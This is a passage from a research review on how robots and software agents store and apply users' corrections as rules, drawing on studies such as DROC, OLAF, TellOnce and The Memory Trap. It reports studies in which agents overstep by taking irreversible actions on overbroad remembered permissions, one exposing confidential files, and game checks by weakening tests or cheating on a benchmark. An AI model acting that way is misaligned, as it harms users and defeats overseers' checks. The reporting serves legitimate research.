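DROC files each note under the name of the task. When a new task begins, GPT-4 picks earlier tasks with similar descriptions, and the program chooses the one whose object looks most like the new object. Descriptions alone could mislead the robot, because a note about "the top drawer" may describe how to grip a knob while the new drawer has a horizontal handle. In any task, the robot can retrieve notes about its own limits and the user's preferences.

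Three of the researchers gave the corrections in five tasks that tested movements, such as hanging a cup on a rack. In the first round, DROC needed fewer than half as many corrections as a program that treated each correction as a new instruction and stored nothing. After two rounds, DROC needed few or none.

Zha and colleagues used seven longer tasks to test whether a lesson carried over to a related task. After learning that one user kept scissors in a white drawer, for example, the robot had to clear a table and put the stationery in the same drawer. They compared DROC with a version that saved whole plans without extracting a lesson from them.

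| What the robot had to learn | Corrections in the new task, DROC | Corrections, saved plans only |
|---|---|---|
| User preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What is feasible | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| Facts about the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

These averages are rough because they come from three trials per task, but they suggest that a general lesson is easier to reuse than a record of what happened. But the robot still needed one correction for every two tasks involving preferences, which are closer to norms than the robot's physical limits are.

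### Changing the robot's policy

*Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes OLAF, a system that instead stores corrections by retraining the neural network that turns camera images into movements. A user watches the robot, stops it when it goes wrong, and types what it should have done, such as moving closer to the cup.

People take a second or two to react, so OLAF assumes that the mistake lies in the short stretch before the stop. It gives GPT-4 a list of small movements in different directions and asks which one best fits the correction. It then relabels the recording as if the robot had added that movement throughout the stretch. Finally, it retrains the network on these recordings and the original demonstrations, to maximise

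E[log π(a | h)]

Here h is the history of images and actions up to some moment, a is the action in the data for that moment, and π is the probability the policy assigns to that action. E is the average over all the data. Hsiung and colleagues' algorithm treats instructions in much the same way, except that GPT-4 supplies the right action in OLAF.

Across four simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 46% of the time on average when it imitated the same recordings without relabelling, and 64% with relabelling based on detailed corrections. It reached 55% when GPT-4 chose the movement without seeing the correction, so about half of the improvement came from knowing when the user had stopped the robot and from GPT-4's own guess about what to do next. Short corrections raised the average only to 57%, so a bare "stop" would have taught the robot almost as much as they did.

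On a physical arm, relabelling raised success from 35.3% to 73.5% in a task that involved putting groceries in a bin, and from 52.9% to 70.6% in one with a drawer and a basket. Each figure comes from 34 attempts after a single training run. A person also steered the arm by remote control after stopping it. The versions with and without relabelling both learned from that steering, so the experiment shows that relabelling helped, but not how much the robot could have learned from words alone.

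Liu and colleagues argue that corrections are better stored in a network than as text. "Move to the left" is useless as a standing rule because the goal may be on the right next time, but a network can learn to connect the movement with what the camera saw. This argument is convincing for movements but applies less to Ana's rule, because her words already specify when to follow it.

### A memory of one person's routine

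Two robot systems from 2026 keep what they learn as text and revise it over days or weeks. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that helps before anyone asks. Its memory pairs triggers with actions, such as bringing the milk when the person pours cereal. The robot groups these pairs by phase of the routine, such as preparing a meal, eating or working. About once a second, a model that can interpret images compares the memory with the latest video and decides whether to help. At the end of each day, the same model uses the video, a log of what happened and any feedback from the user to rewrite the memory.

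The prompt for this review includes the instruction "Err on the side of MORE rules, not fewer." If the person did something that a rule had assigned to the robot, the model should usually treat the trigger as too narrow and add another cue. It should remove a rule only if it is clearly wrong. User feedback takes priority over the model's own judgment.

Lee and colleagues tested the memory on recordings of one person's breakfast and desk routine over five days. The delay before the robot first proposed the right kind of help fell from about five seconds to one. In a second routine, it fell from about 17 seconds to 10. The robot also proposed help more often when none was needed. It correctly proposed nothing in 90% of the moments that called for no help on the first day, but in only 74% by the fifth, compared with 85% for the same model without a memory.

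Filing rules by phase helped. A version with one long list kept proposing to bring milk to someone who was already eating, because it had added "holds the bowl" as a cue. The memory filed by phase also adapted when the researchers switched to a different routine. At first it was worse than no memory, but after one end-of-day review it worked as well as one built from scratch.

A bias towards more rules makes sense if the worst mistake is failing to help, but it could lead a robot to learn the wrong norms. If Ana carries her mug away herself because she doesn't want the robot to touch it, the model would probably infer that the robot should have acted sooner.

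The rule format also leaves no room for prohibitions, because every action has to tell the robot to pick something up and put it next to the person, in storage or in the bin. "Don't throw that away" could narrow or remove an existing rule, but the prompt might then lead the model to add the rule again after a video of Ana throwing out something similar. Lee and colleagues did not test prohibitions or measure how much the user's feedback contributed beyond the video.

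### Rules about what to remember

The humanoid robot ARMAR-7 uses feedback to decide which of its experiences to keep. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) gave the robot a record of what it sees and does, so it can answer questions such as where it put someone's keys. To save space, the robot deletes old entries unless a language model judges them relevant according to a list of written rules. When a user gives feedback, a language model rewrites the list. For example, after feedback that the robot should always remember which object it loads into the dishwasher, the model merged this instruction with a rule about which arm the robot uses for unloading and left the other five rules unchanged.

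The robot can also learn from vaguer remarks. During several weeks of live use, someone asked ARMAR-7 who it had met, and it couldn't name anyone. The user replied, "that would have been important". Like a rebuke, this remark didn't state a rule, but the dialogue software used the earlier question to interpret it as a request to remember people. Later, the robot named someone it had met and gave the date.

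The feedback in the measured tests was much clearer. The researchers generated it from each question, in the form "You should always remember X", and later asked about a similar event. In short simulated histories, the share of fully correct answers rose from 20% to 34%, but it fell from 20% to 14% for a version that could not learn from feedback.

The results on recordings from the physical robot are harder to interpret. Fully correct answers rose from 12% to 20% with learning, but they also rose from 8% to 14% without it. The difference is clear only if partly correct answers are counted too. By that measure, the version with learning improved from 24% to 48%, while the version without it fell from 26% to 22%.

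Even with a suitable rule on the list, the robot had deleted all the detailed records of the event for 64% of the later questions about the short simulated histories, although a summary sometimes remained. Bärmann and colleagues found that most failures occurred when the robot still had the information but retrieved the wrong episode from memory. They also warn that written rules are imprecise and that a language model may invent or accidentally delete rules when it edits the list.

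### Which of the stored rules are norms

Few of these rules are norms. The breakfast rules describe a routine, and nobody has done anything wrong if the milk arrives late. ARMAR-7's rules are mostly one user's preferences about what the robot should remember, even though they begin with "always". They could also conflict with a norm, as a rule to record everyone the robot meets may be unwelcome in a home where guests expect privacy.

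DROC stores several kinds of knowledge together. Some of it describes the robot's limits, such as being able to hold only one object, and some describes a user's preferences, such as not drinking black coffee. The closest to a norm is the lesson that the fork goes on the left, which other people at the table might also expect. OLAF stores movement skills. None of the four systems has a separate place to record who else shares a demand.

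### From a correction to a check

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents, which are software that writes and edits computer programs, rather than robots. It is still useful here because it separates remembering a correction from obeying it. The researchers collected 142 cases from real work in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a user's correction. From these they built 19 tasks with 29 checks, covering areas such as cleaning up, workflow and style. The tasks did not mention users' preferences, so the agents had to get them from whatever rules or memories the researchers supplied.

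| What the agents received | Checks satisfied, average of six models |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| All the rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with a stated scope and a checker | 70.1% |

Mem0 is a memory system that stores past interactions and retrieves those that seem relevant. Agents that used it violated 57.5% of the applicable checks. Retrieval was only part of the problem, since agents given every rule still violated 45%. Some repeated the rule in their plan and then didn't follow it, while others treated it as less important than finishing the task. The last row combines two changes, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from stating the scope and how much from checking.

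TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built in response, first looks for a reusable correction in the user's latest message. It uses the recent conversation to work out what words such as "that" refer to, but it bases the rule on what the user said. It then decides whether the requirement should last, and whether it applies to every task or only to one project. It doesn't store instructions meant for a single task or activate rules whose meaning or scope is unclear.

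The program next records the behaviour, scope, conditions and exceptions, and compares them with its existing rules. It may reuse, revise or replace a rule, or add a new one. It drops an existing requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back. This prevents a careless rewrite from losing a rule, though Ana's flatmates would probably not be so explicit about taking one back.

TellOnce then tries to build a check. For a simple rule without exceptions, this can be a short program, such as one that looks for leftover files. If the rule needs interpretation, the check uses a language model. The check specifies when the rule applies, what evidence to look at and what counts as a violation. To test it, TellOnce writes examples in which an agent obeys the rule, breaks it, or faces a case the rule doesn't cover. A separate call to a language model labels these examples without seeing the intended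 answers. TellOnce activates the check only if the labels match those answers and the check gives the right result on every example. After three failed rounds, it drops the check, though it can still show the agent a clear rule as guidance.

In later tasks, TellOnce selects the rules that apply and shows them to the agent, with a reminder that the user's current instructions take precedence. Each check can return "satisfied", "violated", "not applicable" or "unknown". If it finds a violation, TellOnce can block an action or ask the agent to revise its work, up to a limit.

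Zhou and colleagues tested the whole system with three simulated users, who corrected the agents during a first set of tasks. The researchers then froze each system's memory and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The table shows the percentage of preferences that the agents violated in two sets of tasks, ClawArena and the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. PGMem was the strongest competing memory system.

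| Tasks and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 |

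TellOnce had the lowest rate every time, and the agents did their tasks about as well as without it. Its smallest lead over PGMem, 3 points, is well within the variation between simulated users. The rates are also still high for important tasks. An office agent that broke a third of its user's standing rules would be annoying, and a robot that did so with Ana's belongings would soon lose some of them.

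A coding agent can often revise its answer before the user sees it, but a robot would have to check Ana's rule before it acts, because it can't undo dropping the mug. Evidence would also be harder for a robot to get. A program can check whether a file still exists, but a camera may not show who owns a mug. TellOnce doesn't count "unknown" as compliance, and a robot that gets that result would have a good reason to ask.

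### Text rules compared with retraining

A robot can learn a text rule much faster than it can retrain a network. DROC could use a lesson in the next task, and Lee and colleagues' robot could use one the next day. OLAF's tests involved collecting 80 to 100 new recordings per task and then retraining the network. A trained network reacts faster, though. Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that theirs chose a movement in less than a tenth of a second, while a query to a language model took one to five seconds. Lee and colleagues' model still needed about a second in 2026, which is fast enough to decide whether to clear a plate but too slow to steer a gripper.

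Text is also easier to inspect. Ana could read a list like ARMAR-7's and notice that an exception was missing. She could read the corrections used to train OLAF too, but she couldn't tell from them what the network had learned.

A user could delete a text rule herself, and the robot would stop using it unless another rule or summary repeated the same thing. Removing a lesson from a network is harder because no particular weight contains it. OLAF's designers could leave the correction out of the data and retrain, but Liu and colleagues did not test this, and the robot might still learn the same habit from other recordings. Because text rules are easy to delete, a language model can also remove one by accident.

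Neither text rules nor retraining is reliable enough to leave unsupervised. A robot may fail to retrieve a text rule, or retrieve it and ignore it. Retraining avoids the retrieval step, but in simulation OLAF's robots still failed between 15% and 49% of the time, depending on the task, even after detailed corrections. None of these experiments compared the two methods on the same norm. For Ana's rule, text with a check before each action seems better, because Ana can correct the rule and the robot can explain it. Retraining is better for teaching the robot to hold her mug without dropping it.

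## How stored rules are misapplied, ignored or outdated

Ana's rule has an exception that lets the robot throw her things away if she has said it can. Suppose she tells it to get rid of a pile of old newspapers. The robot asks if she is sure, and she answers, "Just do it, you don't need to ask me." If it then stores "Ana doesn't want me to ask before throwing things away", it has turned a remark about newspapers into a permission that also covers her letters. She may not find out until a letter goes missing. Researchers have studied such failures mainly in software agents, and in one case in simulated home robots.

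### Permissions that spread to other tasks

*RLVF: Learning from Verbal Feedback without Overgeneralization* (2024) described how language models tend to apply feedback about one kind of request to other kinds. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues studied agents that write their own notes and use them in later sessions.

In one experiment, software agents did 20 harmless coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file or emptying a scratch folder. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it not to bother asking, in one of six phrasings. The agent then finished the chore and could save a note about the user for future sessions. Each model went through all 120 combinations of chore and phrasing.

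The researchers then gave the agent its note in a new session, along with a simulated task in which much more was at stake. They used 200 tasks, half about coding and half about everyday matters such as housing and welfare benefits. In each task, an agent that investigated could find a reason to check with the user before acting. Its instructions also told it to be careful with irreversible actions. For comparison, agents did the same tasks with no memory or with a transcript of the earlier chore. The table shows how often the agents acted without checking, averaged over both halves.

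| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

In one example, a user told Claude Opus 4.7 to delete a file they had added to their own machine that morning, and said it didn't need to check with them. The agent saved a note that the user wanted it to skip approval "even for irreversible actions". Later, the user asked it to remove a storage step that kept failing and alerting the on-call engineer. The step limited who could read the stored files. The agent checked with the user in all ten runs without the note, but removed the step immediately in all ten runs with it. In the simulation, this opened confidential case files to everyone who could read anything in that storage account.

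Liang and colleagues distinguish between writing a note that is too broad and applying a note too broadly. In their notation, sc(H) is the set of situations in which the original conversation justifies the behaviour, sc(m) is the set that the note covers, and sc_π(m) is the set in which agent π acts on the note. The agent overgeneralizes in any situation x where

x ∈ sc_π(m) and x ∉ sc(H)

If x is in sc(m), the agent followed an overbroad note. If it isn't, the agent stretched the note itself.

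Better wording can fix only the first problem. A language model that graded 599 notes rated 93% of them broader than the user's instruction. The notes it rated fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. A transcript can't be broader than the conversation it records, so the extra unsafe actions in the transcript column all come from agents applying what they read too broadly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the sixth model, stated a standing rule in only 15% of its notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, but its notes still made it act unsafely more often.

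Agents also overgeneralized procedures. In another experiment, they did ten coding jobs in which the right repair was to update an outdated test, then faced 50 cases in which the test was right and the program was broken. In 82% of runs with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with transcripts. Newer models weren't always safer. On a benchmark that agents can pass only by cheating, notes about test repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but that of the older Sonnet 4.6 by only 4 percentage points.

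The researchers suggest that notes should record the task, the occasion and who gave the permission, and that an agent should ask before relying on a remembered preference to do something irreversible. They also suggest training models to treat such preferences as evidence rather than instructions when the stakes are high. They did not test any of these remedies.

The closest test they ran varied what else was in the agent's memory. When the memory file already held a long, unrelated profile of the user, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules, and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. But the standing rules it did write were about as harmful as before, and three other Claude models showed no consistent improvement.

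These results show that a harmless remark can cause such mistakes, even when no one is trying to mislead the agent. The rates do not measure how often the mistakes happen in ordinary use, because the researchers chose later tasks that the user's permission did not cover.

### Rules that an agent stores but does not follow

An agent may also store the right rule and then break it. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, agents using the memory system Mem0 did this on 57.5% of the applicable checks. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) investigated the problem in *Decision Context* by building five increasingly elaborate memory systems for software agents. The agents worked as financial analysts or customer-support staff in 71 scenarios. In each scenario, the agent received corrections while working on one company and then had to apply them to another.

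The simplest system cut past conversations into pieces and put the pieces most similar to the new task in the agent's prompt. Agents using it met 55% of the corrections' requirements, compared with 10% for agents without memory. In the most elaborate system, a language model rewrote each correction as a command, and the software delivered it when it became relevant. Compliance rose to 95%, with about a tenth as much added text.

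The best clue that wording matters came from the fourth system, which turned lessons from the agent's own errors into commands but passed on people's corrections unchanged. The agents reliably followed the commands and often ignored the corrections. But the system also supplied the commands every time, under a heading that marked them as mandatory, so wording was not the only difference. The final system also changed when rules appeared and how it settled conflicts between them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain from 55% to 95% came from phrasing rules as commands. The same team designed the scenarios, the scoring and the systems.

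Some rules never reached the agent because the search didn't retrieve them. Similarity search converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar subjects get similar lists, and retrieves the closest matches. It can match a rule about which revenue figure to use with a question about revenue. But "include USD" doesn't resemble a question about a company called Beta Inc., so the search misses it when the memory holds many other rules. Vahdat and Vaezipoor solved this by labelling formatting rules when storing them and giving them to the agent at the start of every task. Other rules depend on what the agent discovers during the task, so the system searches again after each tool use.

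Many household norms, like formatting rules, govern how to do a task. "Keep quiet while the baby is asleep" doesn't resemble "Unload the dishwasher", so a robot would need to have that rule at hand whatever it was doing. Ana's rule about her belongings becomes relevant only when the robot recognises that something is hers, so it would need to search its rules again at that moment.

Adding a one-sentence reason to each rule didn't improve compliance and sometimes lowered it slightly, because agents used the reason to decide they could override the rule. This seems to be only weak evidence against Arnold and Scheutz's recommendation to give robots a norm's purpose, since agents given rules without reasons already scored between 96% and 100% on the scenarios about exceptions, generalization and scope, which left little room for improvement. Reasons might help more in a case like Ana's broken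 mug, where following the rule to the letter is the mistake.

If phrasing a rule as a command makes an agent more likely to follow it, that probably applies to bad rules too. Many of the notes in *The Memory Trap* were commands, such as "Just proceed", and for most of the models, the notes caused more unsafe actions than transcripts of the same conversations did.

### Errors that come back after someone deletes them

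Ana could read through the robot's rules and delete any that are wrong, but the robot might write them again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how this could happen in software agents. An agent follows a mistaken rule, and its software records what it did. Later, a language model searches the records for lessons and infers the same rule. Deleting the original rule does not change those records or any rules the model has already derived from them.

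For example, a robot that wrongly believed it must not touch plates would accumulate records of evenings when it left them alone and nobody complained. A language model could easily conclude from those records that the robot should not touch plates.

The researchers express the chance that one round of rule-writing continues the cycle as

q · α · η

Here q is the probability that the records include some the agent produced with a flawed rule in its prompt. α is the probability that the new rule is then flawed too, and η is the probability that the software stores it. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the result is 0.1. Checking new rules before storing them would lower η, and leaving out the affected records would lower q.

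The evidence for the cycle is only suggestive. The researchers counted a rule as flawed if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks for which they had retrieved it. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, rules with a flawed ancestor were more likely to be flawed themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve certain rules mainly for difficult tasks, which would make those rules and their descendants look flawed. The paper also doesn't report how many rules were in each group.

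The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records and their outcomes but not the lessons. For each new task, the software finds similar past tasks and either shows the agent those records or has a language model write guidance from them. The guidance may describe what worked or which mistakes to avoid, and the software chooses the type that has done best on similar tasks. The software discards the guidance after the task.

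On text versions of household chores, online shopping and school science, agents with this memory succeeded 59.9% of the time on average. Without fresh guidance, they succeeded 53.5% of the time when they retrieved stored records, 49.0% with stored lessons, and 49.3% with both. Wang and colleagues also compared discarding the fresh guidance with saving it for later tasks. In all four comparisons, agents succeeded more often when it was discarded, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

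These results support the remedy more than the theory behind it. Saved guidance may do worse simply because it fits the next task less well than guidance written for that task. In a separate test on 30 tasks, the success rate was 23% without lessons, 20% with deliberately wrong lessons (a difference of about one task), and 40% with correct lessons.

A robot using this remedy for norms would have to store what Ana said as well as what it did, because her words are the main evidence for the rule. It would also have to reinterpret her words for each task, and could get them wrong each time. Ana would have no fixed list of rules to check.

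A lesson can be wrong even if a system learns it repeatedly. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system deployed for software agents at IBM. The system merges similar lessons into guidelines and counts how many lessons support each one. One well-supported guideline was to keep reading pages of results until one contained fewer results than the per-page limit. An agent assumed that the limit was 20, but the service sent five results per page, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had completed without memory.

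The team corrected the guideline by hand. Agents now set the limit themselves and continue until they reach an empty page. The system still can't detect when a guideline is wrong, contradicted or out of date, and Jayaram and colleagues wouldn't let such a system run unattended.

Counting support makes more sense for norms, but only if the robot counts people rather than lessons it has drawn from its own behaviour. If ten flatmates object to something, that is good evidence of a norm.

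Deleting every rule with little support would also be a mistake, because Ana may state an important rule only once. Of the 191 guidelines that one model produced in the IBM tests, 144 came from a single lesson. The full set raised the share of tasks the model completed by 9.5 percentage points, while a condensed set of 12 raised it by only 2.9. A weaker model did better with about 29 selected guidelines than with all 199 of its own, so the best number of rules to show a robot may depend on its language model.

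### Routines that change and change back

A rule that was right when the robot stored it can also be wrong a month later. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) tested this problem in simulated homes, using object locations instead of norms. In each home, one resident fell ill on day 14, stayed home for ten days and recovered. In the longer runs, the same person fell ill again on day 32. Some of their belongings moved during each illness. For example, a glass became more likely to be on the bedside table than in the kitchen. The robot wasn't told about the illness and had to find objects by looking in up to three rooms.

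The simplest memory, which used no language model, listed every room where the robot had seen an object, starting with the most recent, and the robot searched the rooms in that order. In two other versions, a language model wrote notes about the home and revised them every night. A fourth version gave the model past sightings of the object instead, and a fifth gave it both sightings and notes.

| Memory | First room correct, ten homes | Drop on day 14, three homes | Drop on day 32, three homes |
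|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings and notes | 85.6% | 57 points | 29 points |
| Sightings only | 85.2% | 47 points | 25 points |
| List of rooms | 82.1% | 59 points | 31 points |
| Notes with conditions | 77.0% | 51 points | 48 points |
| Notes merged into a playbook | 76.0% | 66 points | 63 points |

The drops measure how much accuracy fell on the first day of each illness, compared with the four days before it, for the 14 objects that changed rooms. Robots that kept their sightings lost much less accuracy the second time, while those that kept only notes hardly improved. This result is tentative because each home had only 4 to 11 relevant questions on day 32. When the researchers deleted all sightings from the first illness, accuracy with the list of rooms fell by 61 points on day 32, about as much as the first time.

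The list still started with the room where the robot had last seen the object, so it did not help the robot recognise that the illness had returned. It probably helped by including the bedroom among the next rooms to try. After finding the glass there, the robot could look in the bedroom first for the rest of the day. A version that updated its list only at night did no better during the second illness than during the first.

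The model's notes recorded where things had gone but not why. A week after the first recovery, they contained 426 statements that placed an object where it had been during the illness, and none mentioned that anyone had been ill. More than half gave a time of day as the condition, and 133 were marked "always". In eight further runs, the researchers told the model about the illness the night before it began. The next day, its predictions included the right room for 47 of 59 questions, but in seven of the runs it later dropped the illness from its notes, in one of them after seeing the resident in the office just once.

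If Ana is ill in bed and tells the robot not to clear her bedside table, it might likewise store "don't clear the bedside table in the afternoon". It would then clear the table on a morning when she was still ill, and leave dirty cups there on afternoons after she had recovered. If it deleted the rule when she got better, she would have to repeat the instruction the next time she was ill.

Outdated norms are also harder to notice than outdated object locations. A robot that looks for a glass in the wrong room sees immediately that the glass isn't there, but one that obeys a prohibition may never find out that it has expired. Even if somebody tells it, it may keep following the old rule, as some models did in Kim and colleagues' simulated home.

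### When the robot acts before anyone reads the rule

A robot might write a rule at night and act on it in the morning, before Ana has any reason to check the list. How much this matters depends on whether the rule permits or forbids something. Under the earlier penalties of 10 points for throwing away something she wants to keep and 1 point for needlessly leaving something on the table, one mistake from an overly broad permission does as much harm as ten from an overly broad prohibition. The robot should therefore interpret permissions more narrowly than prohibitions when clearing a table. This isn't true of every job, because a care robot that wrongly believes it may never enter a bedroom could leave someone lying on the floor.

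Liang and colleagues suggest that a robot ask before every irreversible action. This would reduce the danger from permissions, but Ana has just told the robot to stop asking. Often it wouldn't need to ask if it made the action reversible. For instance, it could put newspapers and letters it is unsure about in a box that Ana empties herself, and ask only about things that won't keep.

Letting Ana approve each rule before the robot uses it would catch some errors. But agents misused even fairly narrow notes, so she could approve a sensible rule and still lose a letter. A better test would be for the robot's software to simulate a few tasks that the rule shouldn't affect, such as sorting the post when the rule is a permission about newspapers, and withhold the rule if it changes the robot's behaviour. TellOnce tests its automatic checks in a similar way, but doesn't test the agent's behaviour.

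The robot should also keep Ana's exact words with each rule, and record when she said them and what she was pointing at. An early version of IBM's software lost this kind of information: when it merged guidelines, it dropped, without warning, the record of where they came from. Keeping Ana's words would not prevent every mistake, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in a third of cases even when it had the full transcript. But if a letter went missing, Ana could trace the mistake to her remark about the newspapers, and the robot could use that remark to write a narrower rule.

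## Who may teach a robot, and how it should handle conflicting or harmful teaching

Ana has done nearly all the teaching so far. Suppose that some years later she lives with her seven-year-old son, Leo, and her father, who needs help with washing and medicine. A carer, Ruth, comes every morning, and a friend, Ben, is staying for the weekend. On Saturday, Ruth tells the robot to wake Ana's father at seven, but Ana tells it to let him sleep. Ben asks it to throw out the newspapers in the hall. Leo says he's allowed biscuits before breakfast.

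### Orders, lasting rules and testimony

The robot has to decide separately who may give it an order, who may set a lasting rule, and whose word is good evidence of the household's norms. Ben may ask for a glass of water, but that doesn't entitle him to decide how the robot handles glasses from now on. Leo can't set rules about knives, but if he says "Mum doesn't let anyone use that knife", he is probably right, and the robot can act on his report. His claim about biscuits deserves less weight because he stands to gain from it.

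Having the authority to set rules for a robot doesn't make someone a reliable source about existing norms. Ana can make a rule by forbidding the robot to enter her study. But if she says that nobody in the house minds being woken early, she is reporting a norm, and her father could show that she is wrong.

A single list of trusted users can't capture these differences. One reasonable division would be:

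| Person | Orders for now | Lasting rules | Testimony about norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, owner | Most household tasks | Her belongings and the shared rooms | Good on household habits, weaker on care |
| Ruth, carer | Whatever her care work requires | The care routine she has agreed with Ana's father | Good on care, weaker on family customs |
| Leo, child | Harmless requests | His toys, unless Ana objects | Often good on what adults enforce, poor where he stands to gain |
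| Ben, guest | Ordinary help for a visitor | His own belongings during his stay | Weak on this home, useful on how visitors feel |

Unlike other instructions, "stop" is one the robot should normally obey from anyone, because pausing usually does less harm than carrying on. An exception is when the robot is halfway through lifting Ana's father out of the bath.

Olson and Forbus's first program uses Dempster's rule to combine what different teachers say. It deals only with testimony, so it can calculate how much the teachers disagree but not whether any of them had the right to set the norm.

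### The owner decides

The simplest policy is to let the owner decide. Somebody has to answer for what the robot does, and the owner bought it and can switch it off. People also seem comfortable with robots they have instructed themselves. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) asked participants to rate their sense of agency as users of home robots with four levels of autonomy. The ratings depended mainly on whether the robot acted autonomously and whether a third party helped program or operate it. A robot the user had programmed largely preserved the sense of agency even though it acted on its own. For risky jobs, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, participants preferred robots that prioritized the user's control.

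But those findings support Ana's authority as the robot's user, not as its owner. To her father, she is the third party who programmed the robot. An owner has the weakest claim to authority over other people's bodies, belongings and privacy. In a care home, the owner may be a company that no resident chose.

Ana has a stronger claim over what the robot does with Leo because she is his parent, and she would have that claim even if Ben owned the robot. *Is it always watching?* (2025) studied privacy and security concerns about domestic social robots. Participants who worried about children's use asked for parental controls more often than for anything else, and one wanted the robot to ask permission before using images of their child.

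### Authority follows role

Tying authority to roles would let Ruth change the care routine without letting her decide what happens to Ana's letters. Briggs and colleagues give two examples of what can go wrong without roles. In one, a robot follows a stranger in the street because he says "Please follow me," though he has no authority over it. In the other, a robot that is supposed to stay available in the common area of a care home leaves because a resident asks it to come to her room. The resident has some authority over the robot, but not enough to take it away from its current duty. The robot therefore has to represent its own role as well as the speaker's.

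In *Who's the Boss?*, Pu, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found that children's rules about who controls a robot depend on the context and on the robot's role. The children granted autonomy to teacher robots, but expected classmate robots to act as peers and mentee robots to defer. If Ana's robot asks Leo to teach it about the house, he may reasonably assume he is in charge of the robot.

But roles don't settle every dispute. Ana and Ruth both have some authority over the morning routine, and neither role clearly outranks the other. A robot can also mistake someone's role or believe a false claim to one. The expectations attached to roles may also be unfair. In a family that leaves all the housework to women, a robot that learned roles by watching might take cleaning orders only from men and bring every complaint about the cleaning to Ana.

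### The community decides

Malle (2015) proposed that the community should settle such conflicts. He was discussing *Chappie*, a film about a naive robot that learns from the criminals around it. In what he called democratic robot learning, programmers would hard-code a few fundamental norms, including the prevention of harm, politeness and respect, and the robot would learn the rest from the community in which it is "raised". If one person taught it to share and another taught it to steal, it would ask the community at large who the legitimate teacher was. Malle would rely on the community because at least a majority of its members typically hold its norms.

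That is a good argument for relying on a community's testimony about its norms. If a norm is a standard that a community holds, the robot can hardly do better than ask. It is a weaker argument about who should set the robot's rules, because a community can hold a norm that the robot ought not to follow. Majorities have supported racial segregation and kept women from voting. On a smaller scale, if three people in a house want the robot to film the hallway all night, a fourth who objects still has a legitimate complaint.

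Sharing and stealing are also an easy example, because nearly everyone would name the same teacher. In the dispute between Ana and Ruth, the robot would first have to decide whom to ask, because the family might side with Ana and a group of professional carers with Ruth.

Even an accurate count of opinions can mislead the robot if people support a norm only because they think the others do. A robot that learned and followed such a norm would make it seem more widely supported. Asking people separately what they want themselves and what they think the others want might expose the problem. The robot would also have to ask again from time to time, since a household can drop a norm without announcing it.

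Malle considered hostility between groups perhaps the greatest threat from robots that learn from people. A community can teach a robot to mistreat outsiders. It would not help to ask the community's members who the legitimate teacher is, because the outsiders would not be asked. Malle wrote that society would "somehow" have to protect robots from such teaching.

### Moral limits that no teacher can remove

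One way to protect a robot from harmful teaching is to give it some norms that testimony can't change. Olson and Forbus (2023) added such norms to their norm-learning program in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*. Without them, the program adopts whatever its teachers mostly say, so enough false teaching could lead it to classify stealing as acceptable.

Olson and Forbus wanted a program that would accept new conventions from its teachers but reject teaching that contradicts morality. Their design depends on a distinction from research on moral development. Moral norms, such as the one against hitting your brother, concern matters like harm, rights and justice, and on this view they hold regardless of what a community thinks. Conventional norms, such as the one against eating with your fingers, depend on what a community has adopted. To find out whether a person sees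 a norm as moral or conventional, researchers ask them if the action would be all right if an authority allowed it.

They gave it five moral axioms, which are norms it holds from the start and does not need evidence for. Four are prohibitions, against harming an agent, hindering someone's freedom, unfairness, and hindering access to resources. The fifth is an obligation to help. The program applies an axiom to a particular case by reasoning from facts in a large knowledge base. To judge whether kicking a dog is permissible, for example, it goes through these steps:

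1. It sets up a temporary description of a situation in which someone kicks a dog.
2. It finds the relevant facts, which are that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming one.
3. From these facts it proves that somebody in the situation is harming an agent.
4. An axiom forbids harming an agent in any context, so it concludes that kicking a dog is impermissible.

The program stores this conclusion as knowledge, separately from its beliefs, which come from what people have told it. To judge an action, it uses its knowledge if it has any, and otherwise its beliefs. Its verdict on kicking dogs therefore stays the same no matter how many people tell it that kicking dogs is good.

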